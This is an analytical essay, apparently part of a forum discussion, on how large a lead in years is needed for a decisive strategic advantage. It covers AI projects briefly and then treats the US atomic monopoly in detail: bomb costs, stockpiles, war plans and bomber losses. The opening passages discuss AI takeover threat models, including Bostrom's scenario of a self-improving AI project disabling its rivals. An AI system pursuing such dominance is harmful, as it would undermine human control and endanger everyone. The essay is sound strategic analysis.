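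In the invented example, a leader that makes 10% of its own discoveries never reaches 300, even with a hundredfold speed-up. One that makes 30% passes 300 once the speed-up reaches some value between tenfold and a hundredfold. Kokotajlo's guess about a company with 30% of the research is therefore plausible for a very large speed-up but not for a modest one.

A fixed number of discoveries is a sensible threshold only if each discovery adds about the same to capability. Another reader doubted that they do, because the easiest discoveries in a field usually come first. A new field may advance quickly and then slow down, so different projects could surge ahead in different technologies. One project might gain an advantage in many abilities and another an overwhelming advantage in just one. Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world might require so many abilities that the surges would average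 out and leave the projects roughly level, though he wasn't sure of this.

This averaging works poorly for the atomic bomb, because one weapon gave the United States most of its advantage. The United States also had few secrets left for a lead of that length, because Soviet spies had learned so much. Years therefore seem a better measure of the lead in atomic bombs than discoveries, though they leave out how many bombs the leader can build in that time.

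The gap in capability can also change quickly while the lead in years stays the same. If capability doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable. If it grows a thousandfold every year, the same six months make the leader about 32 times as capable. Bostrom describes an AI project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three months to reach AI far beyond human ability. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would be three months short of the self-improving stage. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable its competitors.

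### Paying for secrecy

Christiano objected to the hoarding model for a different reason. Projects sell their technology and use the income to develop more of it, and they buy access to technology that others have kept private. A project that refuses to sell has less money for researchers and equipment, so competitors that do sell should eventually overtake it.

Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company could support a project for years. His example was the AI company DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. This reply is weaker if AI makes the whole economy grow very fast. If the economy doubled every year, a project with a fixed budget would fall to an eighth of its original share of total spending in three years. Kokotajlo accepted that the project's backers might soon be poor compared with the people funding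 its competitors. Another reader suggested that a company could avoid the problem by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

Kokotajlo pointed out that a government has another option because it can tax. It could let companies sell AI freely, tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. If it spent a constant fraction of national income, the project's budget would grow as fast as the economy. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually "win a war handily", and he expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated. His objection therefore applies mainly to companies. It does not affect his own estimate for the atomic bomb, since the US government paid for the Manhattan Project and did not need to fund it through sales.

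A leader that sells its technology might lose its lead in discoveries but increase its lead in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies and divides the gap between them into the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. Wider use improves the AI through experience, and the extra income pays for more hardware. In some simulations the follower catches up as the technology spreads, but in others a modest head start grows into a hundredfold difference in income. This can happen even though knowledge spreads and AI does not speed up its own development.

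Sytsma also found that a follower is much more likely to prevent this if it acts while the gap is small. The model assumes that AI can do all human work and that both sides can deploy it reliably. The model is therefore better evidence that income can keep a leader ahead than of how long a head start the leader would need.

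## What atomic bombs cost, and how the cost curve sets the minimum lead

A government that is alone in having a new weapon still has to buy enough of it before its rivals catch up, so the lead it needs depends partly on the weapon's price. Christiano's second premise was that atomic bombs did not substantially overtake conventional explosives until about four years after the first ones. By weight, the first atomic bombs were already far more powerful. By cost, they were anywhere from four times worse than TNT to dozens of times better than an ordinary air raid, depending on what the buyer wanted and which estimate of a bomb's price is right.

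### Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

AI Impacts fitted an exponential trend to explosives since gunpowder to get its figure of seven thousand years for the jump in energy per kilogram. A straight-line trend, or one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than three thousand years. The true jump was probably a little larger, because the atomic figure uses the weight of the whole bomb, while the figures for earlier explosives use only the weight of the explosive.

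Nothing comparable happened to energy per dollar. AI Impacts puts the marginal cost of atomic bombs at about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost at $111,000 for the nine bombs built by mid-1946. The same energy cost $10,500 from TNT and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate (all in 2014 dollars). Atomic bombs were therefore somewhat more expensive than conventional explosives if the cost of the factories is excluded, and far more expensive if it is included.

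Correcting the TNT price makes the bomb look more expensive by comparison. The price labelled 1920 comes from congressional hearings on a 1918 spending bill, when the First World War was still on and TNT cost 44 cents a pound. The magazine Appalachian Places gives a price of 15 cents a pound around the start of the Second World War, or $300 a ton in the money of the time. A $25 million bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT cost $1,250 a ton, about four times as much.

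AI Impacts' average cost is also too low, because it treats the $20 billion total from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* as 2014 dollars, when Brookings gives it in 1996 dollars. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. At the inflation rate AI Impacts used for the cost of a single bomb, the average is about $140,000 a ton.

Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. The TNT price leaves out the casing and fuse that an ordinary bomb also needs. The price of the atomic bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before the flight to Nagasaki, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million.

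Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, implied a much lower price when he testified to a Senate committee in December 1945 (transcript posted by the bookseller Ptak, 2019). He had seen a figure of $10 a pound for delivering ordinary explosive to the enemy, which he could not vouch for but thought was "surely not a crazy one". Secrecy kept him from giving the actual figure for atomic bombs, but he said they were more than a hundred times cheaper for the same tonnage. Delivering 20,000 tons at $10 a pound costs $400 million, so he must have thought that an atomic bomb and its delivery cost less than $4 million.

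If the next bomb cost $3 million, its energy cost $150 per ton of TNT equivalent, half the price of TNT itself. Depending on whether Sweeney or Oppenheimer was closer to the truth, atomic bombs either already delivered more energy per dollar than TNT in 1945 or were still some way from doing so. Oppenheimer was in a far better position to know, but he may have been thinking of what bombs would cost once the factories were running smoothly.

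Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, concluded that atomic bombs and TNT cost roughly the same for the same energy. She suspected that the cost of using them changed more abruptly, because a nuclear weapon needs one plane where small bombs need many, and planes and crews seem to cost much more than the bombs. Oppenheimer's figure supports her. If delivered explosive cost $10 a pound and TNT cost 15 cents, the explosive was only 1.5% of the cost and the rest was spent on carrying it to the target, which is why energy per kilogram mattered so much.

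### Deaths per dollar

Christiano's comparison of atomic bombs with firebombing includes the cost of aircraft and crews, at least for the firebombing. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he took a figure of £5,000 per death from a thesis, converted it to "$10k?" and assumed that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people.

His source was probably John Fahey's doctoral thesis. *Britain 1939-1945* put the cost to Britain of the strategic air offensive against Germany at £2.78 billion, including aircraft factories, airfields, fuel and training. That came to £5,914 for every German civilian killed. At about $4.03 to the pound, the rate Britain held for most of the war, this was about $23,800 per death, more than twice what Christiano assumed.

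Fahey's abstract also gives a cost of £2,911 per sortie, but this is probably the cost per ton of bombs. Dividing the total cost by £2,911 gives 955,000, which is very close to the number of tons the British bomber force dropped and far more than the number of flights it made. A cost of £2,911 per ton is a little over $5 a pound, so Oppenheimer's $10 was at least the right order of magnitude.

The number of deaths per atomic bomb is also uncertain. In a 1946 report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the US Strategic Bombing Survey counted 70,000 to 80,000 people killed or missing in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki, an average of about 56,000 per bomb. Christiano's figure of 100,000 is closer to the highest later estimates, which include people who died over the following months.

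The Manhattan Project cost $945 million per bomb if the total is divided between the two dropped on Japan. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, puts US spending by mid-1946 at $2.05 billion, or $228 million each for nine bombs. Adding another 91 bombs at $25 million each brings the average for a hundred down to $43 million.

The average cost per bomb falls this quickly because most of the money went into factories, which could keep making material for more bombs. In Brookings' breakdown, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford account for 84% of the spending, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, for 4%. The project produced only a few bombs, but it cost nearly two thirds as much as all the bombs, mines and grenades the United States bought from 1942 to 1945.

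The American fire raids on Japan are a closer match to the atomic bombings than the British offensive against Germany, because they used the same type of bomber against the same country. The British offensive lasted for years against strong defences, and much of it had aims other than killing civilians. The table below gives the cost of the American fire raids at Oppenheimer's $10 a pound, using the tonnages and deaths in the Survey.

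| Attack | Cost | Deaths | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offensive against Germany | £2.78 billion | 470,000 | 23,800 |
| Average of 93 attacks on Japanese cities | $22.6 million each | 1,850 each | 12,200 |
| Fire raid on Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | $33 million | 83,600 | 400 |
| Atomic bomb, cost spread over 2 | $945 million | 56,000–100,000 | 9,500–16,900 |
| Atomic bomb, cost spread over 9 | $228 million | 56,000–100,000 | 2,300–4,100 |
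| Atomic bomb, cost spread over 100 | $43 million | 56,000–100,000 | 430–770 |
| One more atomic bomb | $25 million | 56,000–100,000 | 250–450 |

Christiano was right that the first two atomic bombs could compete with conventional bombing. Even with the whole cost of development included, they cost about the same per death as an average raid on Japan. With nine bombs, atomic bombing was three to five times cheaper, and with a hundred it was 16 to 28 times cheaper. On these figures, it became ten times cheaper at somewhere between 19 and 42 bombs. The United States had 50 in 1948 by Avey's count, so the estimate that this took "another four years" is too long by a year or more, as Christiano suspected it might be.

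The Tokyo raid is a serious complication because it killed people about as cheaply as a hundred-bomb atomic arsenal would have. But it was exceptional. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey wrote in its wider report on the Pacific war that the attack took the Japanese by surprise and that no later raid on a city was as destructive. If Tokyo is one of the 93 attacks in the average, it accounts for almost half of their deaths. The first atomic bombs also came as a surprise, and later ones might have killed fewer people once residents learned to take shelter.

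Average cost matters to a state deciding whether to start a bomb programme. After August 1945 the United States had already paid for its factories, so its choice was between one more atomic bomb, at $25 million, and one more conventional raid, at about $23 million. For roughly the same money, the bomb would kill 30 to 54 times as many people. Measured by marginal cost per death, the first atomic bombs were already cheaper than conventional raids, with no four-year wait.

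The result is less clear when cost is measured per area destroyed. *William Shockley on the Economics of the “Atomic Bomb Art”* (Ptak, 2008) describes a paper that Shockley, a physicist, wrote in late 1945 for officials working on the control of atomic weapons. He estimated that destroying a square mile cost $600,000 with atomic bombs and $6.5 million with ordinary ones, and he expected the atomic figure to fall by another factor of ten.

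His conventional figure is plausible. In ten days of March 1945, American bombers dropped 9,373 tons on four Japanese cities and destroyed 31 square miles. At $10 a pound, that is about $6 million a square mile. But his atomic figure of $600,000 a square mile requires a very cheap bomb. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles, so it would have had to cost $2.8 million. At Sweeney's figure of $25 million a bomb, the cost per square mile was about $5.3 million in Hiroshima and $14 million in Nagasaki, where hills limited the damage. At that price, the bomb was no better than the March fire raids at destroying buildings, although it was far better than the average raid at killing people.

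### Aircraft and time per target

One reader wanted Christiano to measure time per target instead of dollars per ton. The strategist Bernard Brodie made a similar argument in 1946, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints. Brodie wrote that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively, but the atomic bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time".

One B-29 dropped each atomic bomb. The Survey estimated that causing the same damage and casualties with ordinary bombs would have taken 210 B-29s carrying 10 tons each at Hiroshima and 120 at Nagasaki. If the Nagasaki bomb had hit a larger target without hills in the way, matching it would have taken 270.

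Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project told a press conference that matching one atomic bomb would take 2,000 bombers, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Atomic Bombs Are Called Cheaper to Use Than TNT*. His number is almost ten times the Survey's because he matched the bomb's energy instead of its damage. At 10 tons per plane, 2,000 planes carry 20,000 tons. Many small bombs spread over a city do more damage per ton than one big explosion, which wastes much of its energy on the centre of the target. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the square of the radius, so eight times the energy destroys only four times the area.

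The same confusion affected the politics of the bomb. Physics Today's *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion* quotes Senator Brian McMahon, who told the Senate in 1951 that atomic firepower was "hundreds of times cheaper" than conventional explosives. In the same speech he said that atomic bombs could destroy a dozen war plants for the price of destroying one with TNT. Only the second claim is much use to someone planning a war, because it compares the cost of destroying targets rather than the cost of explosive energy.

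Time per target depends on the whole force as well as on each plane. An atomic mission destroyed a city far faster than conventional bombing could, but the United States had so few atomic bombs that its conventional force still destroyed cities faster overall. B-29s dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July 1945. If 2,100 tons equal one Hiroshima, that was equivalent to about twenty atomic bombs in a month, and planners intended to raise the monthly tonnage to 115,000, or about 55 atomic bombs. The United States had two atomic bombs available that August and only nine by the middle of 1946.

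General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the US Army Air Forces, wrote in 1946 that if the B-29s had carried atomic bombs from the start, they could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day with $200 million worth of bombs (reported in Time's *World War III Preview*). The 147,000 tons of bombs they did drop cost $2.9 billion at $10 a pound, about fifteen times as much. But the atomic attack would have needed about 70 bombs of the Hiroshima type, more than the United States had even in 1948, so the shortage of bombs mattered more than their price.

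### Why bombs became cheaper after 1945

According to Norris and colleagues, shortages of explosive castings and of initiators, the parts that start the chain reaction, slowed early production. Acceptable new castings arrived only in April 1947. The bombs that followed were still heavy and awkward, and crews took a long time to assemble them.

The United States then used its scarce nuclear material more efficiently. By the end of 1947 it was stockpiling cores that combined plutonium with enriched uranium, which was cheaper and more plentiful than plutonium. In the spring of 1948 it tested "levitated" cores, which have a gap around them so that the surrounding metal gathers speed before striking them. Levitation released 75% more energy from the same amount of material, enough to destroy about 45% more area by the cube-root rule. Both improvements went into the first mass-produced bomb, which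 entered production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

The largest gains came after the monopoly ended. Between fiscal years 1952 and 1964, the United States spent $24.3 billion on warheads and the plants to make them, about twelve times as much as on the Manhattan Project, without adjusting for inflation. Output rose from a few hundred warheads a year to thousands.

Thermonuclear bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, brought another sudden jump. The heaviest American ones weighed 42,000 pounds and had the energy of 10 to 15 million tons of TNT, according to Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. That is more than a hundred times the energy per kilogram of the 1945 bombs. However, a ten-megaton bomb destroys only about 63 times the area that a 20-kiloton bomb does, despite having 500 times the energy.

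By 1985 the United States had built about 60,000 warheads for $209 billion in 1986 dollars, or $3.5 million each. The first nine had cost $1.8 billion each, also in 1986 dollars. The average cost had fallen about 500-fold, partly because later bombs were cheaper to make and partly because the cost of the early factories was spread over many more bombs.

A usable nuclear force also needs bombers, missiles, bases and crews, so it did not get 500 times cheaper. Norris and colleagues put spending on these other parts at $1.7 trillion in 1986 dollars, eight times the spending on warheads. McMahon's comparison counted only the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, which left out the bombers and the Defense Department's research. According to a 1998 Brookings Institution audit reported in Physics Today, warheads accounted for 7% of all US spending on nuclear weapons since 1940. At that share, halving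 the price of a warhead reduces the cost of the whole force by 3.5%, so a steep fall in the price of the bomb can leave the cost of attacking a rival almost unchanged.

### From the cost curve to a minimum lead

A simple formula illustrates how the cost of a force relates to the lead its owner needs, though real programmes do not follow it exactly. Suppose the leader has its first usable force, of size *A*, after *T* years of production, and needs a force of size *K* to dominate its rivals. Its budget is fixed, but the force that budget buys doubles every *d* years because weapons get cheaper or better.

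After *t* years, counted from the first working example, the budget buys a force of *A* × 2^((*t* − *T*)/*d*). Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives:

minimum lead = *T* + *d* × log₂(*K*/*A*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the force the leader starts with and the force it needs. A leader that needs 16 times its starting force needs four doublings. The formula assumes the leader's chance ends when the rival has its first working weapon. It leaves out the length of the war, which must be added if the leader has to finish fighting before then.

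The formula also assumes that the budget has to buy the whole force at current prices. That is reasonable if older weapons quickly become useless, but bombs can stay in storage for years. Suppose instead that weapons accumulate, and that each year's budget would buy another *A* at the first year's prices. The waiting time after *T* is then *d* × log₂(1 + 0.693(*K*/*A* − 1)/*d*). For a force 16 times the first one, the two assumptions give:

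| Years for the force a fixed budget buys to double (*d*) | Years added to *T* if the whole force is bought at current prices | Years added to *T* if weapons accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 20 | 80 | 12 |
| Never doubles | No lead is long enough | 15 |

In the simple formula, doubling *K* adds *d* years. If one general thinks a Soviet surrender would take 50 bombs and another thinks 200, they disagree by two doublings, so their minimum leads differ by two years if *d* is 1 and by forty years if *d* is 20. When a weapon improves quickly, even a large disagreement about what domination requires has little effect on the minimum lead. A growing rival can also raise *K* while the leader is still building.

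A sudden jump in cost-effectiveness raises *A*. If the first weapons make *A* at least as large as *K*, the leader needs no further doublings and the minimum lead is just *T*. The atomic bomb brought such a jump in damage per aircraft. One B-29 could do as much damage as 210 had before, a gain of almost eight doublings. The bomb's advantage in destroyed area per dollar was much smaller, and at Sweeney's price there may have been none. A government limited by its number of bombers therefore needed a shorter lead than one limited by its supply of bombs.

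If costs fall steadily, the leader gains by waiting, but each year it waits uses up part of its lead. If costs stay flat, waiting only adds to its stockpile, and it does better to raise its budget. Doubling the budget doubles the force it can buy, which in the simple formula saves *d* years. McMahon said that atomic weapons had taken only three cents of each dollar of American military spending since 1945. In principle, the United States could have increased that share about 33-fold, or five doublings, although new reactors and uranium plants take years to build however much money is available.

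### How quickly weapons get cheaper

The most useful evidence on *d* comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. Economists now call the general pattern Wright's law. At that rate, if the first unit costs *c*, the *n*th costs *c* × *n*^−0.32, so the unit cost halves when total output grows 8.6-fold, or 3.1 doublings.

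This makes *d* about 3.1 times as long as the doubling time of total output. If total output doubles every year, as it can during mobilisation for war, the cost halves every 3.1 years. If a factory makes the same number of bombs every year, the cost halves by about the ninth year and again by the 74th. A state that builds slowly therefore makes its weapons cheaper slowly, and the formula's constant *d* fits only a programme that keeps expanding.

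The economist Armen Alchian tested such curves on American aircraft plants of the Second World War and found that predictions for a particular plant were typically off by about a quarter. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer later studied a wide range of American wartime products. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to improvements that came with time. If they are right, a leader's costs would still fall somewhat even if it couldn't expand production, and building more would speed up only part of the fall.

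Combat aircraft have also shown the reverse trend, with each generation costing more than the last. Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, observed in the 1980s that the price of a fighter had quadrupled about every ten years. At that rate, the number of fighters a fixed budget can buy halves every five years. But each new fighter is better than the last, and whether the budget buys more fighting power depends on how much better.

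Whether bombers became more expensive depends heavily on the effect being measured. A B-29 cost about $640,000 during the war, or $7 million in 1996 dollars at the inflation rate Brookings used for the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* gives $42.9 million for a B-52H of the early 1960s, including development. The price per plane rose about sixfold, but the B-52 could carry about three and a half times the weight of bombs, so the cost per ton of capacity less than doubled. With thermonuclear bombs, the cost per city destroyed fell enormously.

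For the atomic bomb itself, the evidence suggests a *d* of a few years during the monopoly. Going from nine bombs to a hundred is about three and a half doublings of total output, which at Wright's rate would have cut the cost of a bomb by a little more than half in about three years. Levitation alone increased the destroyed area by 45% between 1945 and 1949, which corresponds to a *d* of nearly seven years. If *d* was three years, the simple formula adds twelve years to *T* for a sixteenfold increase in force. If bombs are allowed to accumulate, with nine new ones in the first year, the increase adds only six and a half years.

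The American stockpile grew nineteenfold, from nine bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949. It grew much faster than the price of a bomb can plausibly have fallen, because bombs accumulated and the factories got past their early shortages. This counts against the idea that the cost-effectiveness curve explains why a lead of four years would be enough and two would not. The bomb was already a cheap way to kill people in 1945, at least for a country that had paid for the factories. But the United States had too few bombs, and it got most of them in the last two years of its monopoly.

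## Production time: from the first bomb to a usable arsenal

In April 1950, General Curtis LeMay, the commander of Strategic Air Command, told other air force leaders that his force, which flew the US atomic bombers, could probably guarantee victory if war came in 1950 or 1951 (Strategic Air Command, 1950). Nearly five years had passed since the first atomic explosion, and the American monopoly had been over for eight months. A year earlier, he recalled, the command could have dropped only about 20 atomic bombs on the ninth day of a war. If he was right about both years, the production time, from the first bomb to a usable arsenal, was longer than the monopoly. Besides making the bombs, the United States needed aircraft, crews, bases and target information to deliver them.

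### The stockpile from 1945 to 1952

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official numbers. Some reference works print higher ones.

| Year | Official stockpile | Bombs built during the year | Energy of the stockpile (million tons of TNT) | Higher series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
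| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 35.25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 49.95 | 1,005 |

The higher series appears in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, published in a collection of historical statistics, and in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from NRDC, an American environmental group.

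NRDC's figures are for the end of the calendar year, while the official ones are for the end of the government's fiscal year, then 30 June. A Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), plots the whole official series by fiscal year, and Norris and colleagues also put the stockpile at 13 at the end of June 1947. The official entry for 1945 is an exception, since no bomb had yet been detonated that June.

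Each December figure in the higher series seems to be an estimate, the midpoint between the official figures for the June before and the June after. For December 1948, the midpoint between 50 and 170 is 110. The same calculation, rounded up, gives every figure in the series from 1945 to 1960, so the higher series is probably not independent evidence of a larger stockpile. Anyone who takes 110 as the number of bombs in mid-1948 will more than double the actual number, which was 50.

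According to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), the official U.S. stockpile totals for 1949 to 1961 stayed secret until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released them in 1993. Outsiders had to rely on estimates until then, and in the 1980s Norris and his colleagues put the stockpile at 700 weapons by 1950, more than twice the official number.

The official figures may still overstate how many bombs the air force could have used at short notice. In April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs and had assembled none of them. The yearly production figures also include replacements. In the year to June 1950 the country built 264 bombs and retired 135, including bombs withdrawn for conversion or modification, so the stockpile grew by only 129.

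### How many bombs the planners wanted

In September 1945, five weeks after the attack on Nagasaki, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. The Manhattan Engineer District's *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1945), a file from the army organisation that ran the Manhattan Project, contains the request and the reply. The planners wanted the bombs ready on the first day of a war, and assumed the enemy would be the Soviet Union because they expected it to be the only other outstanding military power for the next ten years.

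They listed 66 cities that made 95% of Soviet aircraft and 97% of Soviet tanks, and calculated the number of bombs in three steps:

1. They allowed up to three bombs for each of the 15 most important cities, which came to 39. Destroying all 66 cities more thoroughly, with up to six bombs each, took 204.
2. They added 10 bombs for air bases that an enemy might set up within range of the United States, and 10 for cutting routes such as the Suez Canal. This made 59 or 224.
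3. They expected to lose 35% of the bombers, and 75% of the remaining bombs to land close enough to their targets. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.75 gives about 48%, and dividing 59 and 224 by 0.48 gives 123 and 466.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that these numbers were excessive. He thought the planners should have assumed that each bomb would damage at least twice the area, and he pointed out that a city could stop functioning without being completely destroyed. He wrote that Hiroshima "no longer exists as a city". If one bomb per city was enough, the same calculation gives 73 bombs for the 15 main cities and 179 for all 66. But Moscow, which covered about 110 square miles, would have needed more than one.

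American planners began studying a war with the Soviet Union in 1946, in papers code-named Pincher. According to the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996), the Joint Chiefs, who headed the armed services, had still not prepared a strategic plan by the summer of 1947, two years into the atomic monopoly. They approved their first joint emergency plan, Halfmoon, in May 1948. Bombers would start attacking from Britain, Egypt and Okinawa within 15 days, while the troops in Germany retreated to French and Italian ports. The plan aimed to make the Soviet Union withdraw to its earlier borders and give up its aggressive policy.

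Trojan replaced this plan in January 1949 and added a list of targets in 70 cities. Destroying them would take 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The next plan, Offtackle, was approved that December. Under it, the air force would drop 292 atomic bombs and 17,610 tons of conventional bombs in the first three months of a war.

These numbers were close to what the United States could supply. If the stockpile grew steadily between the dates with official figures, it held about 120 bombs when the Joint Chiefs approved Trojan, and two months of production would have added about 20. When they approved Offtackle, it held about 227, and three months of production would have added 66, for a total of 293. The planners may have chosen their targets to match the number of bombs they expected to have. If so, the war plans are weak evidence about how many bombs it would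 have taken to defeat the Soviet Union.

The table below shows when the stockpile reached each number, again assuming steady growth between the published figures.

| Requirement | Bombs | Years after July 1945, official series | Years after July 1945, higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cities, one bomb each on target | 73 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Air force minimum of 1945 | 123 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Trojan | 133 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
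| 66 cities, one bomb each on target | 179 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Offtackle | 292 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Air force ideal of 1945 | 466 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The dates differ by less than three months between series, as long as each figure is matched to the right time of year. A two-year lead was far too short to meet any of these requirements, and a ten-year lead was more than enough to meet them all. With a four-year lead, the United States met the air force's minimum with about five months to spare, but it needed about six years to reach the ideal number.

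### What the attack would have achieved

In October 1948, Defence Secretary James Forrestal wrote, "I do not believe that air power alone can win a war." He asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets, and what the bombs would do to the Soviet war effort if the bombers got through.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, answered the second question. This committee of officers from the army, navy and air force assumed that the air force would deliver every bomb in the Trojan plan. It estimated that the attack would:

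- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently;
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million, out of 28 million in the 70 cities;
- do particularly severe damage to oil refining, so that the armed forces would soon run critically short of fuel.

The committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. Most Soviet citizens would see it as proof of what their government had told them about its enemies, and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, but would have increasing trouble sustaining its campaigns.

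If 133 bombs killed 2.7 million people, each would kill about 20,000 on average, less than a third of the toll at Hiroshima. The planners were aiming at industry, and several of the bombs would have fallen on the same large cities. Eight bombs that each destroyed as much as the Hiroshima bomb would have levelled about a third of Moscow. At 20,000 deaths per bomb, it would take about 500 bombs on target to kill ten million people, Sotala's threshold for a major strategic advantage. On these figures, the United States did not have even that lesser advantage when its monopoly ended.

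Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 61% would have landed within 3,500 feet. The 1945 planners considered that distance close enough and had expected 75% of the bombs to land within it.

The committee nevertheless strongly favoured using atomic bombs early in a war, because no other weapon could do such serious damage so quickly. It also expected the bombing to cause a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit if their armed forces and propagandists acted promptly. But the United States had few troops ready to exploit it. The Joint Chiefs accepted the damage estimate when they forwarded the report, but described the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a controversial subject.

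This is good evidence that an attack with about 130 bombs would not have forced a quick surrender. It is much weaker on a longer campaign, because the committee considered only about the first 30 days and said that the effect on industry would depend on later attacks. It also doesn't show whether the Soviet government would have made a smaller concession, such as admitting inspectors, to prevent further bombing.

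### Getting the bombs to their targets

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, had assured the other Joint Chiefs in December 1948 that the bombers would get through Soviet defences. He said that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, the Soviet Union had few all-weather fighters, and its radar gave too little warning. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, objected that the United States knew too little about those defences to be so confident. His objection about the intelligence was reasonable, although the navy was competing with the air force for money.

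The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which applied scientific methods to military questions, gave a more careful answer in February 1950. According to Condit, the group had so little information that it had to invent two levels of Soviet air defence, one weak and one stronger. Unless the real defences were well above the stronger level, it expected 70 to 85% of the planes carrying atomic bombs to drop them in the target area. Each bomb dropped there could destroy half to two thirds of an industrial target, so each bomb sent from base would destroy 35 to 57% of a target on average.

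The group expected the air force to lose about 30% of its bombers in night operations and 50% in daylight. If those rates applied to every flight that carried an atomic bomb, the air force would have lost about 88 bomb carriers at night, or 146 by day, in dropping the 292 bombs in Offtackle. In April 1950, 256 of Strategic Air Command's 512 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. The Command could probably have delivered most of its atomic bombs once, but it would have had far fewer planes for a second campaign. The group also concluded that heavy losses and supply problems made the conventional part of the bombing plan impossible.

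These forecasts imply that most propeller bombers would have got past jet fighters, which some of Christiano's readers doubted. But the United States could not have sustained the losses for long.

The agenda of the U.S. Air Force's *Commanders Conference* (1950) included "current soft spots" in the atomic force, and Strategic Air Command described many of them.

Bases were among the most serious problems. The B-29 could attack targets up to about 2,000 miles away, so it had to fly from Europe or Asia to reach the main Soviet cities. The command planned to use eight air bases in Britain, but three had runways too short for a B-29, and only three had their equipment in place. LeMay warned that without better air defence over these forward bases, he might lose his whole force on the ground. The larger B-36 could reach the Soviet Union from Alaska, but crews might not be able to restart it after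 it had stood outside below minus 30.

The command also had only six teams to assemble atomic bombs. The first strike would use 70 bombs on the sixth day, so each team would have to prepare nearly 12 on average. The assembly teams, their equipment and seven groups of bombers first had to travel overseas, and the air force was short of transport planes.

By April 1950 Offtackle listed 123 target areas, but the command had adequate information on only 60. It would have to photograph many of the others from the air after the war began. It had the equivalent of one wing of reconnaissance aircraft and estimated that it needed four. It had no long-range fighters to protect the bombers, even though part of the route would be in daylight for much of the year. Its radar jamming was about 35% effective, and it had little more than half the electronics technicians it needed.

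The command had still improved quickly. Between January 1949 and February 1950, crews making their first radar approach to an unfamiliar target halved their average error, from about 5,000 feet to 2,500. The selected crews that would carry atomic bombs were averaging about 2,000 feet. The command could now drop 70 bombs on the sixth day of a war instead of 20 on the ninth, more than three times as many. The official stockpile had not quite doubled in the same year, so better organisation must account for part of the gain.

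This also means the stockpile is a poor measure of American power in 1949. The country had about 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, but it could have dropped only a small fraction of them in the first days of a war. LeMay was asking for more money at the conference, so he had a reason to stress his problems but no obvious reason to exaggerate what his force could already do. His claim that it could win is therefore worth taking seriously.

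### Whether more bombs could have come sooner

Some of Christiano's readers took the small US arsenal of the late 1940s as proof that a four-year lead was too short. Others blamed demobilisation for the arsenal's size, and added that a government determined to dominate might have accepted less than a complete Soviet defeat.

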